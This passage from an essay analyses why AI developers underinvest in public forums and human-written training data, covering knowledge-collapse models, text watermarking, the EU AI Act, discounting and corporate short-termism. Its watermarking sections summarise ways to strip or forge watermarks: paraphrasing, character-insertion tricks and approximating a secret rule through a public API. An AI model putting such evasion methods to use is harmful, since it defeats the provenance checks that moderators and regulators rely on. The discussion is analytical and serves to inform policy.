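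Some of the rival's users would then move to the leader. If the decline in its own model costs the leader 0.05 a year but new users bring in 0.08, the leader gains 0.03 a year from the closure, or 0.3 in total at an interest rate of 10%. It would then refuse to protect the forum even if protection were free. The leader can benefit without sabotaging the forum, and an outsider could not tell this motive from ordinary free-riding, because in both cases the developer does nothing.

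The advantage depends on how quickly the subject changes. In the same paper's experiments with 2,000 invented facts, models that inherited their predecessors' weights (the learned numbers) kept more knowledge than models that started afresh, as long as the facts stayed the same. When the facts changed, the models with inherited weights kept more outdated answers. Similarly, an archive of old threads would protect a leader for years in a slow-moving subject, but the leader would need fresh transcripts in a fast-moving one. Competitors can also recover some of the lost knowledge through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

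Smaller developers, by contrast, would gain most from an open web. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) suggests that cleaned and verified public datasets, such as Common Corpus, could let them train without proprietary data. But each would receive too little of the total benefit to justify paying to protect the web, while the companies that can best afford to do so may have the least need for an open web.

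### What the industry would still leave out

Even developers that cooperated perfectly would count only their own benefit. A forum also helps people who read it without using AI, and members who enjoy each other's company. Suppose these people gain another 0.6 a year. The forum is then worth (0.4 + 0.6)/0.1 = 10 to society, 4 to the developers together, and 0.8 to each of five developers. An industry fund could raise the amount developers would spend on protection from 0.8 to 4, but the forum would still die if protection cost 5.

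Contamination creates a similar gap. In the model in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025), producers of low-quality text ignore the harm to readers and to public trust. Readers check too little of what they read because nobody pays them for the benefit to others. When AI becomes cheaper, the supply of low-quality text rises. Developers would count this harm only where it damaged their training data or drove customers away.

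The two interests can also conflict. Developers as a group might prefer human experts to write in a closed system that only they can read, which would give them their data but deprive the public of the forum. A developer can also gain when a forum that competes with it for users declines, as in the Braess model.

### How accurate AI could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the most developed account of what society could lose. Its model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both, and knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge.

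People add to general knowledge as a by-product of working on their own problems. AI that gives accurate advice on a particular case reduces the reward for that work, so people do less of it and add less to general knowledge.

The stock of general knowledge, X, is a precision: the higher it is, the smaller the error in what people believe. It changes from one period to the next according to

1/X_{t+1} = 1/(X_t + λ·I·e_t) + Σ².

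Each person makes an effort e_t, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds. Σ² is change in the world, which makes old knowledge less accurate. People choose more effort when general knowledge (X) is high, because it makes their own findings more useful, and less effort when the AI is more accurate.

Knowledge can collapse if the elasticity of effort, ε, is above 4. This elasticity is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When the stock of knowledge, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the reward for effort is proportional to √X, so the effort people make is proportional to X^(ε/2). If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter of its previous level. People still make half their previous effort if ε is 2, so knowledge recovers, but only an eighth if ε is 6, so it shrinks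 further.

| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | Settles above zero, but lower when AI is more accurate |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Stays high or falls to zero, depending on where it starts |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Falls to zero from any starting point |

Under some further assumptions, people's long-run welfare is highest at a limited level of accuracy, even when the elasticity is below 4. Beyond that level, the loss of general knowledge outweighs the gain from better advice. A larger community (a higher I) always helps, because it gets more shared knowledge from the same effort. Public forums pool knowledge in this way, so the model gives a reason to protect them whatever the elasticity is.

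Acemoglu and colleagues propose two steps for cases in which collapse is possible. If general knowledge is below the tipping point, a regulator would first suspend AI advice until it had recovered past that point. The regulator would then permanently cap the accuracy of the advice at the best level, adding random noise if necessary.

The cap would have to be precise. As I becomes very large, the best accuracy approaches ε/(1 + ε) of the level that causes total collapse. For an elasticity of 6, this is 86%, so a cap set 17% too high would let accuracy reach the collapse threshold. The margin for error is never more than 25% when collapse is possible.

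The model contains no developers, so it cannot show whether they would want to prevent a collapse. Its AI stays as accurate as before about each person's case while general knowledge disappears. Users suffer because they can no longer use the advice, and a developer would lose revenue only once users valued the product less.

### What the critics dispute

Kallel and El Louadi point out that no one has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. A value above 4 means that a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by more than a third. This is plausible for someone looking for a quick fix to a spreadsheet, but less so for a doctor, who has to meet licensing rules and can be sued for mistakes. The elasticity probably varies widely between fields, so a single figure for the whole economy would be of little use for understanding any of them.

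The collapse in questions on Stack Overflow isn't conclusive, since people may still be learning in private. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or companies that receive AI assistants at different times. They acknowledge that this comparison would measure how public contributions respond to AI rather than the elasticity in the model, and that short-run and long-run responses may differ.

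They also object that in the basic model, AI uses general knowledge but never produces any. In practice AI does produce it, for example in mathematics and in predictions of protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension where data generated without human effort keep general knowledge from collapsing to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. AI's discoveries could make up for the lost human effort if they grew fast enough as AI became more accurate.

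In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the assumption that everybody learns for the same private reason. Some people, especially older experts, produce and share general knowledge whatever AI does to the reward for solving their own problems. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose work supports the next generation. Even a few such people would keep general knowledge from falling to zero, but a small, steady contribution might sustain only a low level of it, as in the extension with generated data. A forum's most dedicated members also still need other people's questions to answer.

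Kallel and El Louadi argue that no developer has any reason to cap the accuracy of its own product, and that one that did so alone would lose out to competitors. It would bear the whole loss from lower accuracy but receive only a small part of the benefit to society. A rule for every developer would remove this disadvantage, but only if it applied internationally, and a country that leads in AI has little interest in capping it. Accuracy is also hard to define for a system that answers questions on any subject, and even harder to verify abroad. Kallel and El Louadi think limits are more feasible within professions that already regulate advice, such as medicine, but they prefer to strengthen the ways people share knowledge.

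A less costly alternative is to make answers easier to check. In the earlier example from *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, people's average payoff is 0.70 with or without AI. If checking an AI's answer costs them 0.05, compared with 0.3 for finding it out themselves, and they look further only when the answer is wrong, the payoff rises to about 0.93, because those who check also write down correct information for the next model. Checking improves the outcome as long as it costs less than 0.21. Unlike a cap on accuracy, it gives users a better product, so a developer could offer it without losing them to a rival. Users still need a source outside the AI to check its answers against, which for a rare drug reaction or an obscure software fault may be a forum thread.

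## Marking AI text: a shared benefit at a private cost

A developer that watermarks its chatbot's text may lose users to a rival that doesn't, while forums, readers and other developers share the benefit. Text marking is a rare documented case of this free-riding problem. OpenAI had a working watermark for years and asked its users how they would react to it.

### How a text watermark works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. A watermark makes those draws depend on a secret key. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed one version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It uses the key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary afresh for each new token into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "grey" or "overcast",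 and only "grey" is green. Multiplying the odds of green words by 2.7 gives "grey" a 73% chance instead of 50%. After "2 + 2 =", the same change has almost no effect because "4" already has a probability near 100%.

The detector needs the key, but neither the model nor the prompt. It counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens and calculates

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

Text written without the key is about half green, so z is close to zero. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high. In a 40-token comment, the same share, 65%, is 26 green tokens, and about one unmarked comment in 25 would have at least that many by chance.

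Editing weakens the watermark more than the number of changed words suggests, because each token's colour depends on the tokens before it. If it depends on the previous four and an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the tokens survive with their context intact. The expected green count then falls from 130 to about 107, which roughly one in six unmarked passages would reach.

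Google DeepMind's SynthID changes only the source of the randomness, not the model's probabilities. It draws several candidates for the next token and runs a tournament between them, using secret scores derived from the key. The winners have high scores on average, which the detector looks for. *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that in a test on about 20 million Gemini responses, the thumbs-up rate changed by 0.01% and delays grew by 0.57%. Marking therefore has very little effect on quality or speed, and the main drawback for a developer is how users react to it.

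### What a developer gains from marking

Developers want to keep unmarked machine text out of their training data, partly to limit the risk of model collapse. A developer that marks its output can use its key to find that text in a new crawl and remove it. Rivals can't use the key unless the developer shares it, so this benefit goes to the company that pays for the marking, unlike a healthier forum, which also benefits its rivals.

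It is also limited, because a key can detect only one company's text. Suppose 30% of the pages in a crawl are machine-written, 12% by the developer's own model and 18% by four rivals' models. Each company's detector finds 80% of that company's text and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Filtering with only its own detector would reduce the developer's machine-written share from 30% to about 23%. Filtering with all five would reduce it to 8%, but would also wrongly remove about 5% of the human pages.

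A developer that only wants to recognize its own output doesn't need a watermark. Hamamoto describes an alternative in which the provider stores everything its model writes and looks for matches later. This is reliable but very bad for privacy. However, users would not see a mark on their text, so they would have less reason to switch to a rival.

Forums would gain more from an open detector. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) cites the difficulty of enforcing Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers as a reason to want watermarks. Unlike an ordinary detector, a watermark would give moderators evidence that doesn't depend on how someone's English sounds.

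But the mark shows only that a model chose the words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a translation by Claude carries the watermark, since Claude picks every word. If a patient describes a drug's side effects in Polish and posts Claude's English translation, a filter that deletes marked text will discard the kind of human experience a developer has trouble replacing. A developer would do better to treat the mark as one signal among several.

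### OpenAI's unreleased tool

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years on a safety project at OpenAI, designed a text watermark there in 2022. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had a tool based on this work and had not released it. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024), the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective given enough text. In early June 2024, OpenAI decided to look at less controversial alternatives.

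OpenAI commissioned two surveys in April 2023, and Willison (2024) quotes their results from the Journal. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% expected such technology to produce false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

If 30% of the imaginary developer's users cut their use by a tenth, and its $10 billion in yearly revenue fell in proportion, marking would cost it $300 million a year. That is six times the $50 million it stood to lose in the earlier example, where a programming forum emptied. The survey didn't measure how much less people would use ChatGPT, so the real figure could be far lower or higher.

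OpenAI gave different reasons in public. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it wrote that the watermark survived paraphrasing of individual passages but not translation or rewording by another model. Users could also remove it by asking for a special character between all the words and then deleting that character. OpenAI worried that marking would stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. It also noted that even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them across a large volume of text. It chose to work on images and audio first because it considered them riskier.

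### What the evidence shows about motive

Aaronson gives the most direct testimony in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, an August 2026 blog post. He recalls that OpenAI's leadership worried mostly about the product, specifically that customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a competing model without it. He was close to the work, but the decision wasn't his, and he was writing two years after the Journal's report. Together with the survey, his account makes it very likely that competition was a serious consideration.

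A commercial motive doesn't make OpenAI's public reasons false. Every technical weakness it listed is real, and the company has since published test results confirming that editing damages the mark. The commercial and technical reasons also reinforce each other. Willison points out that someone determined to cheat could use another company's unmarked model, so the only developer to mark its text would lose the customer without stopping the cheating. The concern for non-native writers is also partly commercial, since they are customers.

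A survey about intentions is weak evidence of what people would do, and this one was over a year old by the June 2024 decision. It shows that OpenAI knew of the possible penalty, but not how much the penalty influenced the decision.

Neither Aaronson nor The Decoder mentions anyone inside OpenAI citing cleaner training data as a reason to mark text. Someone may have done so, but if the company had seen a large private benefit in marking its text, that benefit would probably have featured in a debate that lasted about two years.

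OpenAI's objection about evasion is also much weaker for training data. A student hiding a chatbot's help has a reason to reword the text to remove the watermark, but most people who paste an answer into a forum probably won't bother. A developer filtering web data can also miss some machine text as long as it catches most of it. Brookings similarly expects watermarks to work mainly on text from popular models and to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

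### Who marks text in late 2026

Google was first, with SynthID in Gemini in 2024. The other two large companies followed after EU law began to require machine-readable marks.

| Company | Where it marks text | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google (SynthID) | Gemini's text models | Heavily restricted, according to Aaronson |
| Anthropic (a version of SynthID) | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
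| OpenAI (textGrain) | ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU; optional for API customers anywhere | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic began watermarking text from models launched on or after 2 August 2026 and has since added several older ones, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The company says it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

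OpenAI announced textGrain, its text watermark, on 5 October. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's own tests, which had a target false-alarm rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse on mathematics because it leaves less choice of words. According to press reports that Hamamoto cites, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from about 92% to 66%. Changing a quarter of the words reduced it to 17%.

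These numbers make the method much better suited to long blog posts and essays than to forums. Many forum comments are shorter than 200 tokens, and a typical Stack Overflow answer is mostly code, which leaves few free choices of token for carrying a watermark.

OpenAI's change of course doesn't prove what its earlier motives were, since the law would have required some form of marking whatever the company thought. But the watermark it launched had much the same weaknesses it had described in 2024, so those weaknesses didn't make a launch impossible. It also left marking off by default where the EU's rules didn't apply.

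### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on their output, whether text, images, audio or video. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date, and since 2 December to older ones. Very short text is exempt, according to Information Age, and so are tools that only help with editing and don't substantially change what the user wrote. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

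Enforcement has barely begun. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the EU's first complete national enforcement body opened in Poland on 28 October. The office can inspect companies, order changes and impose fines. But the EU is still drafting common technical standards for marks and detectors, so companies can't yet be sure what counts as good enough.

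California's transparency rules took effect in the same week of August as the EU's, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The state requires marking only for audiovisual content, so the rules don't help forums. Aaronson had hoped that California would solve the collective-action problem by making every company mark its text, and he doesn't know why legislators exempted text.

### Does a common duty remove the penalty?

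Nearly 30% of ChatGPT's users said they would use it less if it had a watermark "and a rival didn't". If the law requires every provider to use one, rivals that obey it will have watermarks too. Some people may still use AI less because they dislike any watermark, but that wouldn't benefit a competitor. Within the EU, the law therefore removes most of the disadvantage OpenAI had reason to fear.

Outside the EU, Anthropic is now the one at a disadvantage. An American who objects to watermarks can switch from Claude to ChatGPT, which doesn't mark text in the US by default. Information Age reports that some people have cancelled Claude subscriptions, including a software engineer who asked why text should be marked for someone outside the EU. These are anecdotes, and nobody has published figures showing whether the 30% in OpenAI's survey meant what they said.

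Companies can also compete over how well they mark text. A provider that wants to reassure its users can choose a faint watermark or let few people use the detector, and until the EU finishes its standards, it will be hard to prove that such marking is inadequate. Outside the EU, OpenAI leaves a particularly large gap by making marking optional for API customers. Anyone running automated accounts on a forum would naturally use the API, which lets other software use the model directly, and would have good reason to leave the watermark off.

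The law hasn't produced shared detectors either. Each company's tool detects only text from its own models, and Anthropic's list of eligible organisations includes regulators, newsrooms and researchers but doesn't mention forums or rival developers. Restricting access has a security purpose, because someone with unlimited use of a detector can keep editing a text until it passes. But attackers don't always need a detector. Hamamoto cites an experiment in which Jovanović, Staab and Vechev approximated a secret watermarking rule for under $50, using only a model's public API. They could then remove the watermark more than 80% of the time, or forge it on text the model hadn't written.

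Developers could avoid much of this risk by keeping their keys private and scanning each other's crawls for their own marked text. This would be easier to police than most cooperation between rivals, because each company could test the others' detectors on text from the others' models. A company whose model produces little of the web's AI text would gain the most from joining and have the least to offer.

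### Text that stays unmarked

The duty took effect almost four years after ChatGPT's release. The law firm COBALT explains that text in circulation before 2 August 2026 doesn't need a mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where possible. A developer that wants to use crawls from those years still has to rely on classifiers and quality filters.

Open-weight models leave a gap that will last longer. Their developers publish the learned numbers, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. Google has released SynthID's code for such models, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. The EU's law gives a spammer outside Europe no practical reason to do so.

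An open model can also remove another company's watermark by rewording the text. Hamamoto describes *Mark My Words*, a comparison of watermarking methods in which paraphrasing with GPT-3.5, now a very old model, erased even the most resistant watermark more than 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues have proved that, under natural assumptions, no watermark can withstand every such attack.

If all the large companies marked their models' text, people who wanted unmarked text would have a reason to switch to open models. The undetected machine text in a crawl would then come increasingly from those models and from people who had disguised it. A developer's filters would catch honest users' output but miss much of the spam.

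## How discounting and boom markets shorten the horizon

A developer pays for a watermark or a forum's upkeep now, but the cleaner or fresher training data may take years to arrive. Rivalry makes this a bad investment because other companies share the benefit, and impatience can make it one even for a developer with no rivals. Ordinary discounting did little harm in the selective response example, where new threads brought benefits within a few rounds of training. It matters far more for a forum whose benefits are spread over decades.

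### When destroying a resource pays

In *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark showed that the sole owner of a renewable resource may make the most money by destroying it. This happens if the interest rate is well above the rate at which the stock can grow and the owner still makes a profit on the last few animals. Suppose someone owns whales worth $100 million, the population grows by 5% a year, and a bank pays 10%. Leaving the whales alone adds $5 million to the owner's wealth in the first year, while selling them all and banking the money adds $10 million.

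Extinction is less likely if the profit per animal changes with the size of the catch. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, by Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, found that a high interest rate then makes extinction the best plan only if the stock starts small. The owner of a large stock may do better to sustain it.

A developer that draws away the people who write a forum's threads is doing the equivalent of selling off the whales. It has to compare the revenue from answering a question now with the later revenue from the thread that the question would have started. A higher interest rate makes it more likely that answering now pays better.

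The forum's size probably matters too, because people post where they expect others to reply. A forum that has lost most of its members may grow back so slowly that even a patient developer has no reason to save it. Stack Overflow may already be in that position, although protecting it might have been profitable in 2022.

### The risk of losing the market

A developer that supports a forum today may no longer be a leading company when the benefits arrive. Let h be the yearly risk that it loses its market position for good and a successor gets the benefit instead. The developer then receives next year's benefit with a probability of 1 − h, the following year's with a probability of (1 − h)², and so on. A benefit of B a year is worth

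B(1 − h)/(1 + r) + B(1 − h)²/(1 + r)² + … = B(1 − h)/(r + h).

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which protecting a forum costs 1 and brings all developers a combined 0.4 a year, with an interest rate of 10%.

| Yearly risk of losing the market | Value to a sole developer | Value to a developer with a 40% capture share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 2.53 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 0.72 |
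| 20% | 1.07 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.28 |

A 30% yearly risk of losing the market has the same effect on a developer as cutting its yearly discount factor from 0.91 to 0.64. A sole developer stops paying when the risk passes about 21%, while one with a 40% capture share stops at about 5%. The forum is still worth as much to the industry, because whoever takes over the market will also want the forum's threads.

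A leading AI company's risk of losing its position is hard to estimate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, describes a poor third quarter. Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others, which Mowshowitz attributes to its models having fallen behind in practical use. Its revenue still grew by 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. A company with a 30% yearly risk of losing its position would have only a one in six chance of keeping it for five years. That seems too pessimistic for the largest developers, though not for small ones.

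Stewardship can also increase the risk. Suppose the developer's whole business earns 10 a year and the risk is 20%, so the business is worth 10 × 0.8/0.3, or 26.7. If sending users to a forum raises the risk to 21%, the value falls by 1.2 to 25.5, and the developer loses more than the 1.07 it would gain from protecting the forum. A developer that sees even a slightly higher risk of falling behind may therefore decide not to send users away. Paying a forum's hosting bill doesn't add to the risk in this way.

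### How a boom could make managers impatient

In a boom market, investment and valuations rise fast on expected future profit. Investors who pay for profits many years away might be expected to want companies to protect their future training data. The argument that booms have the opposite effect rests on four premises:

1. Investors judge a company mainly by the growth they can see now.
2. Managers gain from a high valuation now.
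3. Investors can't tell a company that is investing in a shared source of data from one that is simply doing badly.
4. A company that holds back for the sake of that source loses users to its rivals.

If all four are true, managers will neglect the loss of human text even when preventing it would be good for their company.

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows how managers could behave this way even when investors are rational. In the model, part of a company's earnings will last and part is luck, and investors see only the total. Managers can raise this year's earnings, and lower next year's, by skipping an investment that outsiders can't observe. They have a reason to do so because they will sell some of their shares at this year's price.

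Investors know about this temptation and mark down reported earnings to allow for it, so they aren't fooled. But they would also mark down the earnings of a manager who resisted it, making the company look worse than it is. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since managers would do better if everyone could trust them to invest properly.

His solution implies that managers accept a hidden investment only if its return over the next year is at least H, where

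1 + H = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r).

Here π is the fraction of their shares that managers sell each year, and α is the weight that investors give to this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. An extra dollar of earnings raises expected earnings in every future year by α, so it adds α/r to the company's market value. These are the minimum returns at an interest rate of 10%, calculated from Stein's formula:

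| Fraction of shares sold each year | Current earnings say little about the future (α = 0.1) | Current earnings say a lot (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 22% | 45% |
| 10% | 34% | 83% |
| 20% | 65% | 175% |

Real managers are unlikely to turn down a sure return of 100%, but the table shows how much even a modest interest in today's share price can distort decisions. This pressure can come from selling shares, but Stein gets the same effect if managers fear a takeover or know they will soon have to raise new money.

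Much stewardship is a hidden investment in his sense. If a chatbot sends more of its users to forums, outsiders see its usage fall and can't tell whether the developer chose this or people prefer a competitor. Investors can more easily recognise an announced payment to a forum as an investment, so impatient managers have less reason to cut it.

Stein's managers try to increase earnings, whereas investors in a boom may care more about growth. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies that must divide their effort between growth and profit margins, and that adjust their strategy to whichever stock market investors emphasise. If investors want growth, a donation to a forum matters little to them because it reduces only the margin, but sending users away reduces growth itself. Such a boom would therefore discourage sending users away, which is also the form of stewardship that rivalry discourages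 most.

Shareholders may also want managers to be short-sighted. Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong (2006), in *Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets*, model a market in which investors disagree and pessimists have trouble betting against a share. Its price then includes the value of being able to sell it later to somebody too optimistic. Shareholders can gain by paying managers for short-term share performance, because managers will then act to raise this speculative part of the price. For example, if managers drop a project worth $5 a share in the long run to grow faster, excited buyers might push the price up by $12. Shareholders who sell gain $12 a share, while the buyers own a company that is worth less than before. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets*, report empirical support for the theory.

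These two explanations have different remedies. If investors could see the hidden investments, the managers in Stein's model would have no reason to skip them. More information would help less in a speculative market, where current shareholders gain from the neglect of long-term investment at the expense of overoptimistic buyers.

### Are companies short-sighted in general?

Many economists doubt that companies focus too much on the short term. Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago, in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, points out that critics have made this charge for decades. If companies had neglected their future for that long, their profits should have suffered by now, but American corporate profits have stayed high. Investors have also paid high prices for young companies that were still losing money.

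Investors also don't have to hold a share for long to benefit from a company's long-term plans. As *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains, they can sell at a profit well before an investment pays off if the share price rises when the market learns of the plan. This reasoning works for a new factory or data centre, but less well when a company holds back and outsiders mistake its restraint for weakness.

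The best-known evidence on the other side is *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, which compares American companies listed on the stock market with similar private ones. The listed companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. Stein's model predicts this pattern, since α is high in those industries. But companies choose whether to list, so the two groups may differ in ways the comparison missed.

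Stein offers a smaller piece of evidence from Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker. An Analog subsidiary invested in young technology firms, and those firms' losses didn't appear in Analog's own profits until an accounting change in 1985. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's spending on its own research kept growing. This suggests that managers respond to how a cost appears in the accounts, although this is only one company and it may have had other reasons to cut back.

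Kaplan's argument offers little reassurance about the public web, because high profits are evidence that companies look after their own future, and most of the harm from an empty forum falls on other people. A company could invest its shareholders' money for the long term and still do nothing to keep the forum active.

The stock market is also hard to blame, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies throughout Stack Overflow's collapse after November 2022. Private companies can face similar pressure when they need to impress investors before the next funding round. But Stein expects start-ups to face less pressure over earnings, because their current results are such a poor guide to their future. He reports a joke among analysts of young technology companies: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Mowshowitz now describes Anthropic as profitable,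 so it may be starting to face more of this pressure.

### Why firms invest in data centres but not in forums

AI companies commit huge sums years ahead, which is hard to explain if they care only about short-term profit. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company had $131 billion in cash when it filed to sell shares.

In Stein's model, even impatient managers would spend heavily on data centres, because investors can see them. He expects plant and equipment to be among the last things they would cut. A rise in a company's share price when it announces an investment doesn't prove that its managers are patient either. If they accept only projects with exceptionally high returns, investors will welcome each one.

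Another explanation is that companies take a long view of assets they own but not of assets they share. The risk of losing the market could lead one company to do both. Suppose a data centre costs 1 and earns 0.4 a year for five years, with an interest rate of 10% and a 30% yearly risk of losing the market. If the income stopped when the developer lost its position, the data centre would be worth only 0.63, so the developer shouldn't build it. But the developer could rent the machines to whichever company replaced it. If the rent matched the lost income, the data centre would be worth 1.52 whatever the risk. A developer that has spent money protecting a forum can't recover it in this way, because the new leader can already read the forum for free.

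In practice the rent could be much lower, particularly if demand for AI had fallen across the industry. Whether a company can stop others from using the computers it pays for also matters more than whether it owns them, because it can keep rivals off computers it only rents.

Data centres also differ from forums in that a new one can begin to earn money within months, and investors can see it. Spending on data centres therefore isn't enough to show that forums get so little mainly because rivals share the benefits. The market for expert-written training data is a better comparison. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on this data, although outsiders can't easily judge its value. Like a forum, it supplies new human knowledge, but rivals can't copy it from the public web. This suggests that sharing explains the neglect of forums better than poor visibility does. Impatience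 remains a possible explanation, because hired experts deliver their work in weeks.

### If human-level AI comes first

A developer might also neglect the web because it expects to build human-level AI within a few years and to have little use for new web text after that. This would not be short-termism, since a company with the same expectation would have the same reason to neglect the web even if it gave next century's profits full weight.

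Mowshowitz's reading of the Anthropic filing comes close to this view. He describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Forethought's argument that data shortages won't prevent very rapid AI progress also fits this view. Neither Mowshowitz nor Forethought argues for letting forums decline, though. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how soon the developer expects such AI and how certain it is.

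Suppose that protecting the forum again costs 1 and brings a sole developer 0.4 a year, but only until new web text becomes worthless:

| New web text becomes worthless after | Value of protecting the forum |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.69 |
| 3 years | 0.99 |
| 5 years | 1.52 |
| 10 years | 2.46 |
| Never | 4.00 |

The developer should refuse to pay if it is sure this will happen within three years. If the benefits start two years later, it should refuse even with five years left, because protection is then worth only 0.82.

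Uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive weakens the argument considerably. A sole developer that sees a 50% chance of it arriving after three years, and a 50% chance of it never arriving, values protection at about 2.5 times its cost. That developer should still pay unless it is more than 99% sure of the early date. A developer that captures only 40% of the benefit should refuse once it thinks the early date more likely than not. Expecting human-level AI soon is thus a much stronger reason not to pay when rivals would share the benefit.

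New human writing probably wouldn't become worthless either, because even a very capable AI would need patients' own accounts of a new drug. The AI could interview patients itself, so its developer would still need people but would have less need for a public forum.

The same expectation can also shorten a company's horizon by making it fear losing the market. If a company believes that the first developer with self-improving AI will leave the others behind, it will hesitate to spend money on a forum when that money could speed up its own research. It then has a reason to hurry even if it still expects to need human writing later. Buying computing power makes sense either way, so the huge commitments to data centres are not evidence against this explanation.

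### Google's refusal to let publishers opt out

Google's treatment of publishers is one of the better-documented cases of a company choosing how much control to give the sites it depends on. After Google introduced AI Overviews in 2024, a site could keep its text out of them only by also giving up the preview text under its ordinary search links. Bloomberg reported in May 2025, citing evidence from the US government's monopoly case against Google, that the company had considered a separate opt-out, which an internal document listed among several options. Google didn't offer it. The company said the document was an early list that didn't reflect what was feasible or what it had decided. Its head of search testified that separate controls for each feature would be extremely complex.

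The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, ordered Google to change this on 3 June 2026. 陳 (2026), in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*, a report from Taiwan, gives the main terms:

- Publishers can refuse to supply AI search features and still appear in ordinary results.
- They can stop Google from using their content to fine-tune its models, which means further training after pretraining.
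- Google must name and link its sources clearly in AI answers.
- It has nine months to make all the changes and must publish a compliance report every six months.

The order also protects a site's search ranking, as Stan (2026) notes in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*. This removes one of the main uncertainties for publishers, at least in the UK. Google plans to offer the controls worldwide and was already testing them with a few British sites, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). The European Commission, which opened an antitrust investigation in 2025, is also concerned that publishers had no way to refuse.

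Short-term profit may explain the refusal, since AI answers help Google compete with chatbots and work better with more sources, but market power explains it at least as well. Most publishers couldn't afford to leave Google's search results, so Google could use their text in AI answers without giving them anything in return. A very patient monopolist would have done the same as long as it expected publishers to keep writing. The British regulator based its order on Google's dominant position in search, and it hopes the opt-out will help publishers negotiate licences.

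Google's technical objection looks weaker now that the company plans to introduce the controls everywhere. It may also have decided that they will do it little harm, since it can still write overviews from other sites' pages when one publisher opts out. Impatience would be the better explanation only if Google had expected its policy to reduce the supply of human writing and had gone ahead anyway, and the court evidence doesn't show that.

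### The share offerings of 2026

SpaceX, which has an AI division, raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, even though US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The rise shows strong demand for AI shares in a weak market, but first-day gains of this size are common and don't prove that buyers were overoptimistic.

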